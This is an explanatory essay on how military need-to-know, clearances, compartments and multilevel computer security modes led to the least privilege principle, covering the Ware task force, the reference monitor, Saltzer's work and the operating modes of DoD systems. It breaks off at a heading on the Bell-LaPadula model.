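# Need-to-know and multilevel security as military ancestors of least privilege

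## Clearances, compartments and need-to-know

Under the need-to-know rule, armed forces and intelligence agencies give people only the secrets their jobs require. They also require a security clearance, which is a finding, after an investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to a given level of sensitivity. From the late 1960s, designers of shared computers tried to build both rules into their machines. Their work is called multilevel security because a single system holds data at several levels of sensitivity and serves users who are not all cleared for everything in it. The two rules are also among the ancestors of least privilege, the computer security principle that each program and user should have only the access needed for the job.

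Since before computers existed, military organizations have had to share secrets with people they cannot fully trust. Pilots and translators of intercepted messages need secret information to do their jobs, and no background check can establish for certain who will later sell a document or lose one. So agencies estimate how trustworthy each person is, and restrict what each person can see in case the estimate is wrong. Designers of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, reading data and acting over many steps) now face a similar problem, because an agent is of little use without access to files and accounts, and nobody can yet be sure what it will do with them.

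### Levels, compartments and caveats

The United States classifies information first by the harm its disclosure would do. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines three levels. Information is Confidential if one could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Everything else is Unclassified, which *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), a Defense Department task force report, treated as a fourth level for the convenience of computer designers.

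An official who classifies something for the first time must be able to identify or describe the damage, and in cases of significant doubt must choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. Most labels involve no such judgment, because anyone who copies or summarizes classified material carries its marking forward to the new document. The government's oversight office counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal year 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), and has published no government-wide count since. The original decisions are not especially reliable either. An Air Force notice of August 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification partly to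 outdated programs.

Levels do not take subject into account, so documents are also assigned to compartments, which are named subject areas that each require their own access approval. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, gives the example of a NUCLEAR compartment for everything about nuclear weapons. To read a document marked "SECRET, NUCLEAR", a person needs both a Secret clearance and approval for NUCLEAR. A document in two compartments requires approval for both. The level and the set of compartments together make up the document's security label. Compartments apply at every level, so someone with a Top Secret clearance but no NUCLEAR approval cannot read even a Confidential document about nuclear weapons.

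Compartments are expensive to run, and the rules discourage them. Under Obama's order, only a few of the most senior officials can set up a special access program, a formal kind of compartment. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access criteria for its classification level will not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review each program every year.

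Caveats are a looser family of restrictions. Ware lists "No Foreign Dissemination", "U.S. Eyes Only" and "Not Releasable Outside the Department of Defense". Landwehr explains that a caveat refers to some property of the person, such as citizenship or authorship, rather than to a clearance the person holds.

The caveat with the most unusual effect is originator control, or ORCON, which requires the originator to approve any further release of a document. Without that approval, a holder may not pass the document even to a colleague with the right clearance and an obvious need for it. The justification is that the agency that recruited a source can judge the harm from a leak better than a reader in another office. ORCON is an exception, because Obama's order by default lets one agency pass another's classified information to a third without asking, provided the recipients meet the ordinary conditions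 for access. If a document dates from before the order took effect, an agency that received it still needs the originator's consent by default to send it outside.

### Two conditions for access

Ware's glossary defines a clearance as the privilege, based on a prescribed investigation, of formal access to classified information when a person's work requires it. It defines need-to-know as an administrative action certifying that an individual requires specific classified information to perform assigned duties. A clearance alone is not sufficient for access, but a clearance and need-to-know together are "necessary and sufficient".

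That formula works only if "clearance" includes approval for any compartments, and it leaves out caveats. A British liaison officer with a clearance and a pressing need still cannot read a document marked "U.S. Eyes Only". The present American rule, set by Obama, requires a favorable determination of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. To meet an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland, however, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, keeping both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum.

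The 2009 order still appears to be in force. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute described classification as governed almost exclusively by executive order, and linked to the 2009 order.

A clearance investigation reduces the chance that an insider is a spy, but it can miss one, so need-to-know reduces how much a spy can take. Ware accepted that the government had adequate standards for judging the reliability of the people it cleared, but he held that designers still had a "severe obligation" to limit the damage a subversive insider could do. He thought a secure system should isolate each person from every part of the system that they don't need.

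Some invented numbers show how much the second layer can contribute. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees and 1,000 secret documents, and after vetting, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy who copies everything within reach. If everyone can read everything, a single spy is enough to lose the whole collection, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Halving the error rate of the vetting lowers this only to 39 percent. If the vetting stays the same but each document has only 20 readers, the chance of losing any particular document is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 percent, and the agency should expect to lose around 20 documents rather than 630. Real spies also recruit colleagues and borrow passwords, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

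Another reason to restrict readers who have the right clearance is that facts that are harmless on their own can be sensitive in combination. Someone free to browse everything at one level can assemble combinations that nobody has labeled. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something the individual items do not. Landwehr gives the example of a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", each of which could be unclassified on its own.

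### Who decides, and for how long

An agency head or a designated official decides whether a person is eligible for access. A separate executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, requires approval to be based on a favorable judgment of a background investigation. Higher clearance levels require more extensive investigations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), while most agencies judge the results for their own employees.

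Eligibility can last for years. Agencies enroll people in continuous vetting, which produces alerts about them after the first investigation ends. Eligibility also outlasts the job for a time, so a soldier who leaves the service can often keep it when moving to a defense contractor. Someone who returns after more than five years away from government goes through initial vetting again.

Need-to-know is much narrower. Obama defined it as a determination that a prospective recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function. It therefore applies to a particular person, piece of information and task, and the justification ends when the task does. Even former presidents and their appointees need a waiver to read classified files, and the appointees may see only items they originated, reviewed, signed or received in office. An agency must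 also establish that a person needs access before it begins the clearance procedure.

In Landwehr's account of ordinary practice, the person who holds a document judges whether a colleague needs it, a less formal process than Ware's "administrative action" suggests. He contrasts this with the rules on levels, compartments and caveats, which have the force of law. People in the field call those rules mandatory access controls because no holder may waive them, whereas the holder's judgment of need is a discretionary access control.

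The reasons for this division of work are mostly practical. A compartment covers a subject that somebody can name in advance, and few enough people need it that an office can approve each of them and keep a list. Everyday need-to-know changes with every assignment. An office that tried to rule on each pairing of 1,000 employees with 10,000 documents would have ten million decisions to make, and many would be out of date within weeks. The holder usually knows what is in the document and what the colleague is working on. Holders can be careless or too obliging, but as long as they follow the mandatory rules, a mistake about need exposes the document only to someone who already has the clearance and approvals for it.

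### The Manhattan Project

The best-known American example of compartmentalization is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that his rule was that each man should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else. Most workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making.

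Scientists complained that the rule kept people from information they needed. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known example in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Staff at Oak Ridge were handling enriched uranium without knowing how a chain reaction starts, and a visiting physicist saw that the way they stored it could cause one. The Los Alamos laboratory had to press the Army before Feynman could go and explain the danger. Need-to-know depends on someone judging what a job requires, and here the people who decided did not understand the job well enough.

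Nuclear information has had its own rules ever since. Ware described how the Atomic Energy Commission guarded it as a special category with its own "Q-clearance", and the Atomic Energy Act still governs it alongside the executive order.

### A worked example

Suppose three officers at an air base have all signed nondisclosure agreements. Captain Adams has a Secret clearance and organizes fuel convoys. Major Brooks has a Top Secret clearance with NUCLEAR approval and inspects the weapons store. Colonel Cole commands the base and has a Top Secret clearance but no compartment approvals. The safe holds four documents. The fourth comes from an intelligence agency that has approved its release only to Cole.

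| Document | Adams (Secret) | Brooks (Top Secret, NUCLEAR) | Cole (Top Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel timetable: Confidential | Yes | No: no need | Yes |
| Weapons store inspection: Secret, NUCLEAR | No: no approval for the compartment | Yes | No: no approval for the compartment |
| Air defense plan: Top Secret | No: clearance too low | No: no need | Yes |
| Threats to convoy routes: Secret, ORCON | No: originator has not approved | No: no need, and originator has not approved | Yes |

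Rank plays no part in these decisions. Cole outranks Brooks and has an equally high clearance, yet Brooks may not show Cole the inspection report on Cole's own base. Cole and Brooks can change some of the other decisions themselves. If Brooks explains that the inspection depends on where the air defenses are, Cole may decide that Brooks needs the plan and hand it over. Cole cannot decide alone to share the report on convoy routes with Adams. Adams has the clearance for it and arguably needs it more than anyone, since the captain's drivers use those roads, but the intelligence agency has to agree first.

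A clerk who knew nothing of the base's business could work out the refusals based on level and compartment by comparing labels, but could not fill in the cells that depend on need. Computer designers later formalized this comparison of labels as "dominance".

### How many people hold clearances

Nobody produced a comprehensive official count of American clearance holders before 2010, according to *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). GAO's 2009 estimate of 2.4 million was too low by nearly half. Official totals then rose to a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4,249,053 in fiscal year 2015, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. The latest annual report available to ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) was for 2019, when 4.2 million people were eligible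 for access, 1.3 million of them with Top Secret clearances.

More recent figures come from a quarterly report by the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming the vetting process. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, gives the report's total as roughly 5.5 million people eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026. Only about 2.2 to 2.4 million were "in access", meaning that their jobs required classified information. More than three million people had therefore passed the investigation but did not currently need the information it entitled them to see.

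It is unclear whether these numbers cover the whole government, because ClearanceJobs attributes them to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The underlying records are also poor. GAO checked 305 statistics, including counts of clearance holders, from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. But the order of magnitude is not in doubt, and it affects how far an agency can rely on vetting alone. Even if investigators misjudged only one person in 100,000, a population of 5.5 million would include about 55 people who should not have passed.

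## How need-to-know entered computer design as least privilege

While computers ran one job at a time, an agency could protect the secrets in them by controlling access to the room. Operators ran programs in batches, and users collected printouts from the computer center. Between jobs, the staff could erase sensitive data or lock away the tapes that held it. Ware described this physical isolation as the traditional basis of computer security.

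Time-sharing made the locked room much less useful, because a guard at the door could not keep a Secret file from someone who used the computer from outside. A time-sharing computer switches rapidly among many users, who work at terminals that may be in other buildings. By 1963 MIT had one that could serve 24 people at once, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of computer security in the American military (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). The users' programs and data sat in the main memory together, and neither the operators nor the other users could see who was at each terminal.

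Universities had to stop programs from overwriting each other, but they did not worry much about one user reading another's data. In spring 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computer conference that classified work needed more protection. Some memory protection then on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own area but let it read there. Peters wanted designers to block both, and he said they must consider programs hostile. He also wanted only a few well-tested pieces of code to have unrestricted access to memory, so that whoever had to approve the system could have some confidence in it. He thought a properly designed operating system would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra, but that estimate proved too low.

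### The Ware task force

Around the same time, a large defense contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the Defense Department realized it had no policy for this. In October 1967 its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) organized a task force on the security of shared computers under the Defense Science Board. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired the task force, and its members came from intelligence agencies, contractors and universities.

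The task force reported in February 1970. The department kept the report classified Confidential until 1975, although a note in Ware's original printing said that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. According to a covering memorandum, existing security directives prohibited resource-sharing systems altogether. The task force wanted contractors and military centers to be allowed to run them, partly because nobody could learn to secure such systems without operating some.

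The report demanded that people be isolated from what they did not need. Agencies had previously done this by keeping anyone without the right clearance away from the machine. On a shared computer, uncleared users and users with Top Secret clearances would be connected at the same time, so the computer itself had to track and apply each person's clearances and restrictions.

Ware made a system security officer responsible for entering those restrictions. The officer would normally verify clearances with the organization's security officials and need-to-know with the office responsible for the information. The system also needed convenient ways to update the record when people's assignments or need-to-know changed. Being able to authorize other people did not entitle the officer to read the files, and a separate administrator had to set limits on the officer's own access.

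Ware's task force concluded that contemporary technology could secure a "closed" system, in which every user had a clearance and worked over protected terminals and lines, but not an "open" one, which also served uncleared users at unprotected terminals. It therefore warned against putting classified information in an open system unless its owners could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. One reason was that nobody could verify that a large piece of software was free of errors, and the software changed frequently.

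A failure would also be worse in an open system than in a closed one. If a closed system sent someone the wrong file, Ware thought, this was much like a cleared employee coming across a classified document they were not authorized to see. An open system might send the file to someone nobody had investigated. The task force was therefore willing to let a computer enforce need-to-know among people who had been vetted, but it advised against substituting the computer for vetting.

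### Programs that act against their users

Computers also created a problem that paper files did not have. Landwehr observed that a shared computer, unlike a safe or a pencil, is not passive. A program can leak a document to an outsider without the knowing cooperation of the person using it, which a pencil cannot easily do. If someone writes a program that displays documents and a colleague with a higher clearance uses it, the program can also save a copy of each document where the programmer can read it, and the colleague will see nothing unusual. Such programs are now called Trojan horses.

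Even software written without malice is harder to check than a pencil. Landwehr noted that a computer may need its terminal software, editor, file system and disk software to work together correctly to record a document's classification, and that different people may have written each of them.

Applying need-to-know only to people does not solve this problem. Captain Adams, the convoy organizer in the earlier example, has a Secret clearance and needs the fuel timetable. Suppose Adams runs a program that sorts the timetable by date. If the program inherits all of Adams's permissions, it can read every file Adams can read and copy those files anywhere Adams can write. Adams has passed an investigation and needs the files, but the program's author may satisfy neither condition. It would be better to let the program only read the timetable and write one output file. A malicious program could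 still garble the sorted timetable, but it could not read or change the report on convoy routes.

Similarly, Ware's task force recommended that each part of the operating system's supervisor, the software that controls the machine, have only as much freedom as its job required. It wanted as much of the supervisor as possible to run under the same restrictions as users' programs. It also discouraged programmers from writing routines that took information from other routines without asking for it. Here the task force cited the dangers of faulty programming and machine errors but did not mention spies.

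### The Anderson panel and the reference monitor

Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought that the Ware task force had listed many problems and offered almost no solutions, so in 1972 he commissioned another panel. Edward Glaser, a computer scientist who had led the Ware task force's technical panel, chaired it, and James Anderson, a consultant, compiled its contributions. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) was harder on the Ware Report than Schell was. He wrote that the report's criteria for secure hardware and software were necessary but not sufficient, and might even have done harm.

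The panel concentrated on the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get around the security controls. Most military systems dealt with this threat by clearing every user for the most sensitive information in the machine. Anderson wrote that this eliminated internal penetration "by definition", but it would not stop a spy who had a clearance. Designers of commercial operating systems had dismissed the idea that a customer would deliberately attack the system, so the controls they built were meant to contain accidents and errors.

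Teams of testers had tried to break into several systems, and every attempt known to the panel had succeeded. Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would have proved little, since testers can miss flaws that exist. He also argued that security had to be part of the design from the beginning, because fixing flaws one at a time could not make an existing system secure. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the panel estimated that the Air Force lost $100 million a year because it could not share computers safely, and proposed $8 million of research.

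The research was to be based on an idea of Schell's, the reference monitor. This is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user or program may do. The panel set three requirements for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

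The first two requirements are necessary because checks are useless if an attacker can alter or bypass them. The third is necessary because nobody can be confident that a monitor meets the first two if it is too large to examine. The panel called the software part of the monitor a security kernel. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* had already described isolating the security mechanism so that people could scrutinize it.

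A reference monitor only enforces its list of permissions. If the list allows every program to read every file, even a monitor that works perfectly will approve every read request. Designers therefore also needed a rule for deciding which permissions to put on the list.

### Saltzer's principle

Jerome Saltzer, one of the designers of the MIT time-sharing system Multics, wrote in a 1974 article that every program and every privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". He called this the principle of least privilege.

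Saltzer gave three reasons for least privilege. Privileged programs have fewer chances to interact, so unintended or improper uses of privilege are less likely. Accidents do less damage. And if someone suspects that a program has misused a privilege, fewer programs need to be audited.

The first reason is stronger than it may look, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of programs. Among 50 privileged programs there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs in which one might interfere with the other, compared with ten pairs among five programs. If only two of the five can change the password file, someone investigating a suspicious change to it has to read only those two.

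In 1975 Saltzer and his colleague Michael Schroeder published a revised version of the principle. It covered every user instead of only privileged ones, and it changed Saltzer's least "amount" of privilege to the least "set of privileges". "Set" is more accurate because privileges can't all be ranked on a single scale. Permission to read the payroll, for example, is neither more nor less than permission to restart the machine. They added that if a system could have internal "firewalls", designers could use the principle to decide where to put them. Their explanation ends with the military rule of need-to-know as an example of least privilege.

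Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the 1975 article. Two of the others, checking every access and keeping the mechanism small and simple, closely match requirements for the reference monitor. Another, refusing access unless somebody has explicitly granted it, is also the default under need-to-know.

### Is need-to-know really an ancestor?

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Saltzer got the idea of least privilege from need-to-know, though calling need-to-know an example of the principle does not show that he did. He was a member of the technical panel of the Ware task force, and two papers by that panel supplied most of Ware's technical recommendations, including the one to give each part of the supervisor only the freedom it needs. So several years before he published his principle, Saltzer had worked with people who were trying to build need-to-know into computers.

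But the designers of Multics had another motive before the task force existed. At the same 1967 conference where Peters spoke, Glaser explained in *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* that the designers had divided the supervisor into separate modules. They assumed that accidents would happen and that people would occasionally get past the supervisor, and they wanted to limit the resulting damage or loss of information. Glaser called this "compartmentalization". The argument applies equally to a university with software bugs and no secrets, though the word may remind a military reader of compartments for secrets. Saltzer and Schroeder also credited Glaser with suggesting in 1965 that access should depend on explicit permission.

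Saltzer's reasons for least privilege resemble Glaser's more than a security officer's. They concern interactions, accidents and audits, and would apply even if every user were loyal. The 1975 article also departed from military habit by recommending that designers not keep their protection mechanisms secret, and it acknowledged that some people used to military security disagreed.

The two lines of descent are hard to separate completely. ARPA helped pay for Multics, and much of MIT's interest in time-sharing came from earlier work on an air defense system, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Glaser helped design Multics and was also prominent in both military studies. Least privilege most likely grew out of need-to-know and fault containment together, among a small group of people who were working on both. It is fair to call need-to-know an "ancestor" if that means one of several. Least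 privilege later influenced military practice in turn, when the Defense Department required it for some of the systems it evaluated.

### How the two rules differ

| | Need-to-know | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | People, nearly all of whom already have clearances | Programs as well as people |
| Which actions are covered | Learning classified information | Anything the system can permit or refuse, such as reading, changing or deleting a file |
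| Who decides | The holder of the information or the office responsible for it | The principle does not say |
| When access ends | When the assignment no longer requires it | When the job is complete, which for a program may be a fraction of a second |

The wider range of actions matters because disclosure is only one threat to information. Landwehr listed two others, unauthorized modification and unauthorized withholding. Changes are harder to detect on a computer than on paper, where altering a document tends to leave traces and there may be other copies to compare it with. On a computer there is often only one copy. A driver who needs to read the fuel timetable usually has no reason to change it, so a computer should grant the two permissions separately.

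A computer can also give someone less than a whole document. Saltzer and Schroeder described programs that would stand between a user and a file and reveal, for example, only an average of the figures in it. This is a finer restriction than a holder of paper documents can easily manage, but averages can still reveal individual figures. Suppose ten employees earn an average of $50,000, and the nine other than Smith earn an average of $49,000. Anyone who can ask for both averages can work out that Smith earns $500,000 − $441,000 = $59,000. Landwehr cited studies showing that databases that answer almost any statistical question are relatively easy to compromise in this way.

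Least privilege is probably weakest on the question of who decides what a program needs. Under need-to-know, the person who wants a document has to convince someone else. Under Saltzer's principle, a program should get what its job requires, but the principle does not specify who judges what that is. In practice the judgment often falls to the programmer, who has a reason to ask for too much: a missing permission makes the program fail and users complain, while an extra one causes no failure and may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

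Ending access is easier with programs than with people in one respect. An officer who moves to another post still remembers the air defense plan, whereas a program can lose a permission completely the moment it finishes. But any copies the program has made remain, and the permission may have to end while the program is still running. Saltzer and Schroeder considered an owner who suddenly realizes that a file someone is using contains sensitive data. Cutting off the user at once may badly disrupt their work, but the owner may be unwilling to let them finish.

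## Four ways to run a computer that holds classified data

An agency that distrusted its software could still let people share a computer safely if all of them were allowed to read everything on it, because the software then didn't have to withhold data from anyone. The more the users differed in what they were allowed to read, the more the agency depended on the software to enforce those limits.

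A directive of December 1972 set American policy on this choice. A month later, the Department of Defense's *ADP security manual* (1973) gave techniques for setting up and testing shared systems. The directive was revised as the Department's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988), usually cited by its number, 5200.28. It requires a designated official to approve each computer for one of four "modes" of operation.

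The modes differ in their answers to three questions about the users. "Formal approval" here means that the data's owner has documented a person's permission to see a particular category of the data, such as a compartment.

| Mode | Is every user cleared for all the data? | Is every user formally approved for all of it? | Does every user need all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
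| System high | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Partitioned | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Multilevel | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The last two definitions overlap, because a system can also qualify as multilevel if some users lack only a formal approval. Intelligence agencies called their version of partitioned mode compartmented mode. According to *A Guide to Understanding Information System Security Officer Responsibilities* (Lee, Flahavin and Lane, 1992), every user needed a clearance for the most restricted intelligence in the machine, but formal approval only for the intelligence they would see.

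The demands on the software grow from the top of the table to the bottom. According to Lee and colleagues, a dedicated system needs no technical access controls because a locked door is enough. A system-high computer must enforce need-to-know, for example with a list of permitted readers for each file. A multilevel computer must enforce need-to-know, formal approvals and classification levels.

The directive's definition of a user includes people who prepare input for the computer and people who receive its output before a responsible person has reviewed it. A warehouse worker who has never touched a terminal but gets unreviewed printouts is therefore a user. If that worker has no clearance, the computer cannot run in any of the first three modes.

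### An installation with 40 users

Suppose a headquarters has four collections of data: supply records classified Secret, war plans classified Top Secret, and two sets of Top Secret files in the compartments NUCLEAR and SIGNALS. It has 40 users:

- 16 supply clerks have Secret clearances.
- 12 planners have Top Secret clearances but no compartment approvals.
- 6 weapons specialists have Top Secret clearances and approval for NUCLEAR.
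- 4 intercept analysts have Top Secret clearances and approval for SIGNALS.
- 2 senior officers have Top Secret clearances and both approvals. One of them, the director, needs all the data.

If the headquarters puts everything on one machine in dedicated mode, only the director can use it. Clearing the other 39 people would not help, because they would still not need most of the files. The practical solution is to buy four machines, one for each collection, and admit to each machine only people who need everything on it. The director then has to use all four. If some planners work only on plans for Europe and others only on plans for Asia, the war plans need two machines.

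In system-high mode the planners can share a machine, because its software can keep the Asian plans from people who work on Europe. But a single machine for all four collections would require all 40 people to have a Top Secret clearance and both approvals, and only the two senior officers have all three. The headquarters would have to obtain 16 more Top Secret clearances, 32 more approvals for NUCLEAR and 34 more for SIGNALS. The number of people approved for nuclear secrets would rise from 8 to 40, mostly so that clerks could look up supplies, so a sensible security officer would keep four machines.

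Partitioned mode needs only two machines. The 24 people with Top Secret clearances share one of them, and its software keeps users out of compartments they aren't approved for. The 16 clerks work on a separate Secret machine, unless the headquarters pays for 16 more investigations.

In multilevel mode, all 40 people can use one machine, and nobody needs a new clearance or approval. The software must now keep the clerks out of the war plans. It must also stop a program a planner runs from copying those plans into a file a clerk can read.

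### Changing the level of a machine

An agency that cannot afford four machines can use one machine at four times, a method called periods processing. The headquarters might process the supply records in the morning for everyone, the war plans in the afternoon for the 24 people with Top Secret clearances, and the compartmented data in the evening.

Between periods, the staff must purge the machine. Mahoney (1978), in *Revision of DoD ADP Security Directives*, described the procedure at Air Force sites, where people called it "color changing". Operators finished all the work at one level, cleared the memory and started a new copy of the system. They also had to detach terminals whose users were not cleared for the next period. The 1988 directive extends the purge to disks and any other equipment that can store data, and requires operators to disconnect the machine from outside networks first.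 The more sensitive the data, the more certain they must be that nobody can reconstruct it.

The purge matters when the machine goes from Top Secret to Secret, but a clean copy of the system is also useful when it goes from Secret to Top Secret. Without one, someone in the morning's Secret session could leave a Trojan horse to collect war plans during the afternoon's Top Secret session, and hope that the next purge missed its hiding place.

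Each color change took 20 to 45 minutes. It could disturb one to two hours of work, because operators refused long jobs beforehand and saved files on backup tapes. Mahoney estimated that the changes could use 10 to 20 percent of a system's capacity. This is plausible, since even two changes a day could disturb two to four hours of work, or 8 to 17 percent of a 24-hour day. Users also had to wait for access. For example, a planner who received an urgent question at ten in the morning could not consult the war plans until the afternoon.

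According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), security officers also worried that a purge might leave Top Secret data in memory or on the disk, and some sites bought separate computers for their most sensitive work to avoid the risk.

### The price of relying on people

Software failures do limited harm in dedicated and system-high modes, the same advantage that Ware's task force saw in closed systems. If the file permissions on a system-high computer stop working, the files reach only people with the clearance and formal approvals for them.

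Agencies paid for this in several ways. Mahoney reports that securing each remote site at the Air Force Data Services Center cost an estimated $50,000. The center also acquired a separate time-sharing system so that people in open offices could do unclassified work. Other organizations bought extra computers for the same reason, or obtained clearances for people who only wanted to do unclassified work on a classified machine.

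Users of a system-high computer must also protect every printout at the highest level the computer handles until an authorized person has reviewed it. This applies even to a list of fuel drums that contains nothing sensitive, because users cannot rely on the machine to identify it as harmless. The 1988 directive makes an exception for computers whose software has passed a fairly demanding evaluation. If the headquarters printed 200 short reports a day and a reviewer spent three minutes on each, the review would take ten hours a day. Tapes and disks must carry the marking of the most sensitive data they have ever held until someone erases them by an approved method or the data becomes less sensitive.

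These procedures were too slow for some military work. Commanders needed to combine intelligence with information about their own forces, but it was often impossible to clear everyone in an operations center for the intelligence. So a cleared intelligence officer selected part of it and handed it over. Mahoney thought this would become unacceptable as the pace of operations increased, and argued for multilevel computers.

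### The price of relying on software

Multilevel mode avoids most of these drawbacks, but a single software flaw can give Top Secret files to someone cleared only for Secret. Mahoney thought that flaws in software were worse than flaws in physical security. A weakness in a building's defenses may let an intruder in some of the time, whereas an intruder can exploit a flaw in an operating system at will, possibly for years, without anyone noticing. This contrast is a little too sharp, since a thief with a copied key can also come back, though the thief has to enter the building each time and can carry away only a limited amount of paper.

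For this reason Mahoney wanted stricter rules. The existing directive required systems to protect classified information with "reasonable dependability", and Mahoney proposed "certified dependability" instead. The rules already required computers to record logins, file accesses and classified output. Mahoney also wanted them to record failed attempts and changes to people's permissions, and to let a security officer watch these events as they happened.

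The 1988 directive also includes least privilege among its minimum requirements, though in a weaker form than Saltzer's. Users should have access to all the information their clearances and formal approvals entitle them to, and no more. Access that depends on need-to-know must also be essential to an authorized government purpose. The requirement limits users but not the programs that act for them, so a program that inherited all of Captain Adams's permissions would still comply.

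On December 2, 1976, the Air Force approved a version of Multics at its Data Services Center to serve people with Secret and Top Secret clearances at the same time. It was the first operational system in the Defense Department to be certified for multilevel use. Its designers added controls based on the military access rules but did not try to rule out a hostile penetration. The Air Force reduced that risk mainly through procedures and by controlling who could use the system and where. Every user had at least a Secret clearance, so Mahoney called this kind of operation "controlled" rather than "open".

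Few systems followed it quickly. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, listed ten completed projects to build secure systems. Only the Air Force's Multics had a multilevel certification listed, and Landwehr put a question mark beside it. ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system that Weissman had described, was certified only for system-high operation. The 1988 directive used the gap between the least-cleared user and the most sensitive data to set the grade of evaluated software required, and classed the widest gaps as beyond the technology of the time.

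System-high mode also carries a risk that multilevel mode avoids. In the example, putting everyone on one system-high machine would mean approving 32 more people for nuclear secrets, and any of them might be a spy. The agency would accept this definite exposure to avoid a larger one that might never happen. Agencies were probably right to distrust the software of the 1970s, given how easily testers broke into it, but more reliable software could make multilevel mode the better choice.

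### Protection levels and risk management

The modes disappeared gradually from American policy. In 1995 the Department of Defense's supplement to its rules for contractors, *DoD 5220.22-M-Sup 1*, still had a section on them. At the end of the 1990s the intelligence agencies replaced them with five "protection levels", which depended on the same three questions. Level 1 corresponded roughly to dedicated mode, level 2 to system high and level 3 to compartmented mode. Levels 4 and 5 divided multilevel mode according to how far the users' clearances fell short of what the data required.

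The new scheme covered integrity, meaning that data stays correct, and availability, meaning that people can get at it when they need it, as well as secrecy. The manual, one of the Director of Central Intelligence's *DCI Directives*, set separate basic, medium and high requirements for integrity and for availability. The modes could not express these requirements. A dedicated computer that controls a missile and one that stores old reports could have the same answers to the three questions, although a fault in the first would be far more dangerous. The Department of Defense made a similar change when *DODI 8500.2* (2003) required the department's components to assign "mission assurance categories", which reflected how much military operations depended on a system.

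The Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, later replaced the process of certifying and approving systems. The Defense Security Service (2018), which oversaw contractors' classified computers, organized its guidance around the framework's six steps. Staff first categorize a system by how much harm a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability would do. They then select security controls, implement them and assess whether they work. An official decides whether to authorize the system, and the staff monitor it from then on.

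The framework is more flexible than the modes because an agency can adjust individual controls to the system. But it's also harder to summarize. An outsider who knew that a machine ran in "system high" mode could tell that every user had the clearance and approvals for everything in it. The outsider would have to look at the access rules and the list of users to learn the same thing about a system authorized under the framework.

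### Separate networks on one desk

The arrangement behind system-high mode remained in use after the name fell out of use. The Defense Department built separate networks for different levels: NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for information up to Secret, and JWICS for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Everyone on a network is cleared for its level, so the software mostly has to enforce restrictions narrower than clearance. Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst with a valid clearance, was still able to copy large numbers of files from the Secret network. Separate networks still appear to be the norm in 2025 and 2026.

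One reason is that multilevel products, according to Cryptosmith, rarely provided the degree of security that military and intelligence customers wanted. They were also expensive to develop and had few potential buyers, so they did not spread into ordinary commercial products.

Separate networks require a lot of equipment. If the headquarters in the example had one network for each of its four collections, and everyone had a computer for each collection they were allowed to read, the 16 clerks would need one computer each, the 12 planners two, the 10 specialists and analysts three, and the two senior officers four. That makes 78 computers for 40 people. A keyboard switch removes some of the clutter by connecting a single keyboard, mouse and screen to whichever computer the user selects, without connecting the computers to each other. Moving a file from one network to another requires separate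 equipment and rules.

Virtual machines can also remove most of the extra computers. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one physical computer can run several of them, each attached to a different network. The headquarters would then need only 40 computers, but it would again depend on software to keep the levels apart. The layer that separates the virtual machines can be much smaller than a full operating system, which makes it easier to check. Some early evidence suggests that this helps. Landwehr reported that testers found an IBM system based on virtual machines significantly harder to break into than some others, though he also knew of no system that had withstood a serious attempt.

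## The Bell-LaPadula model

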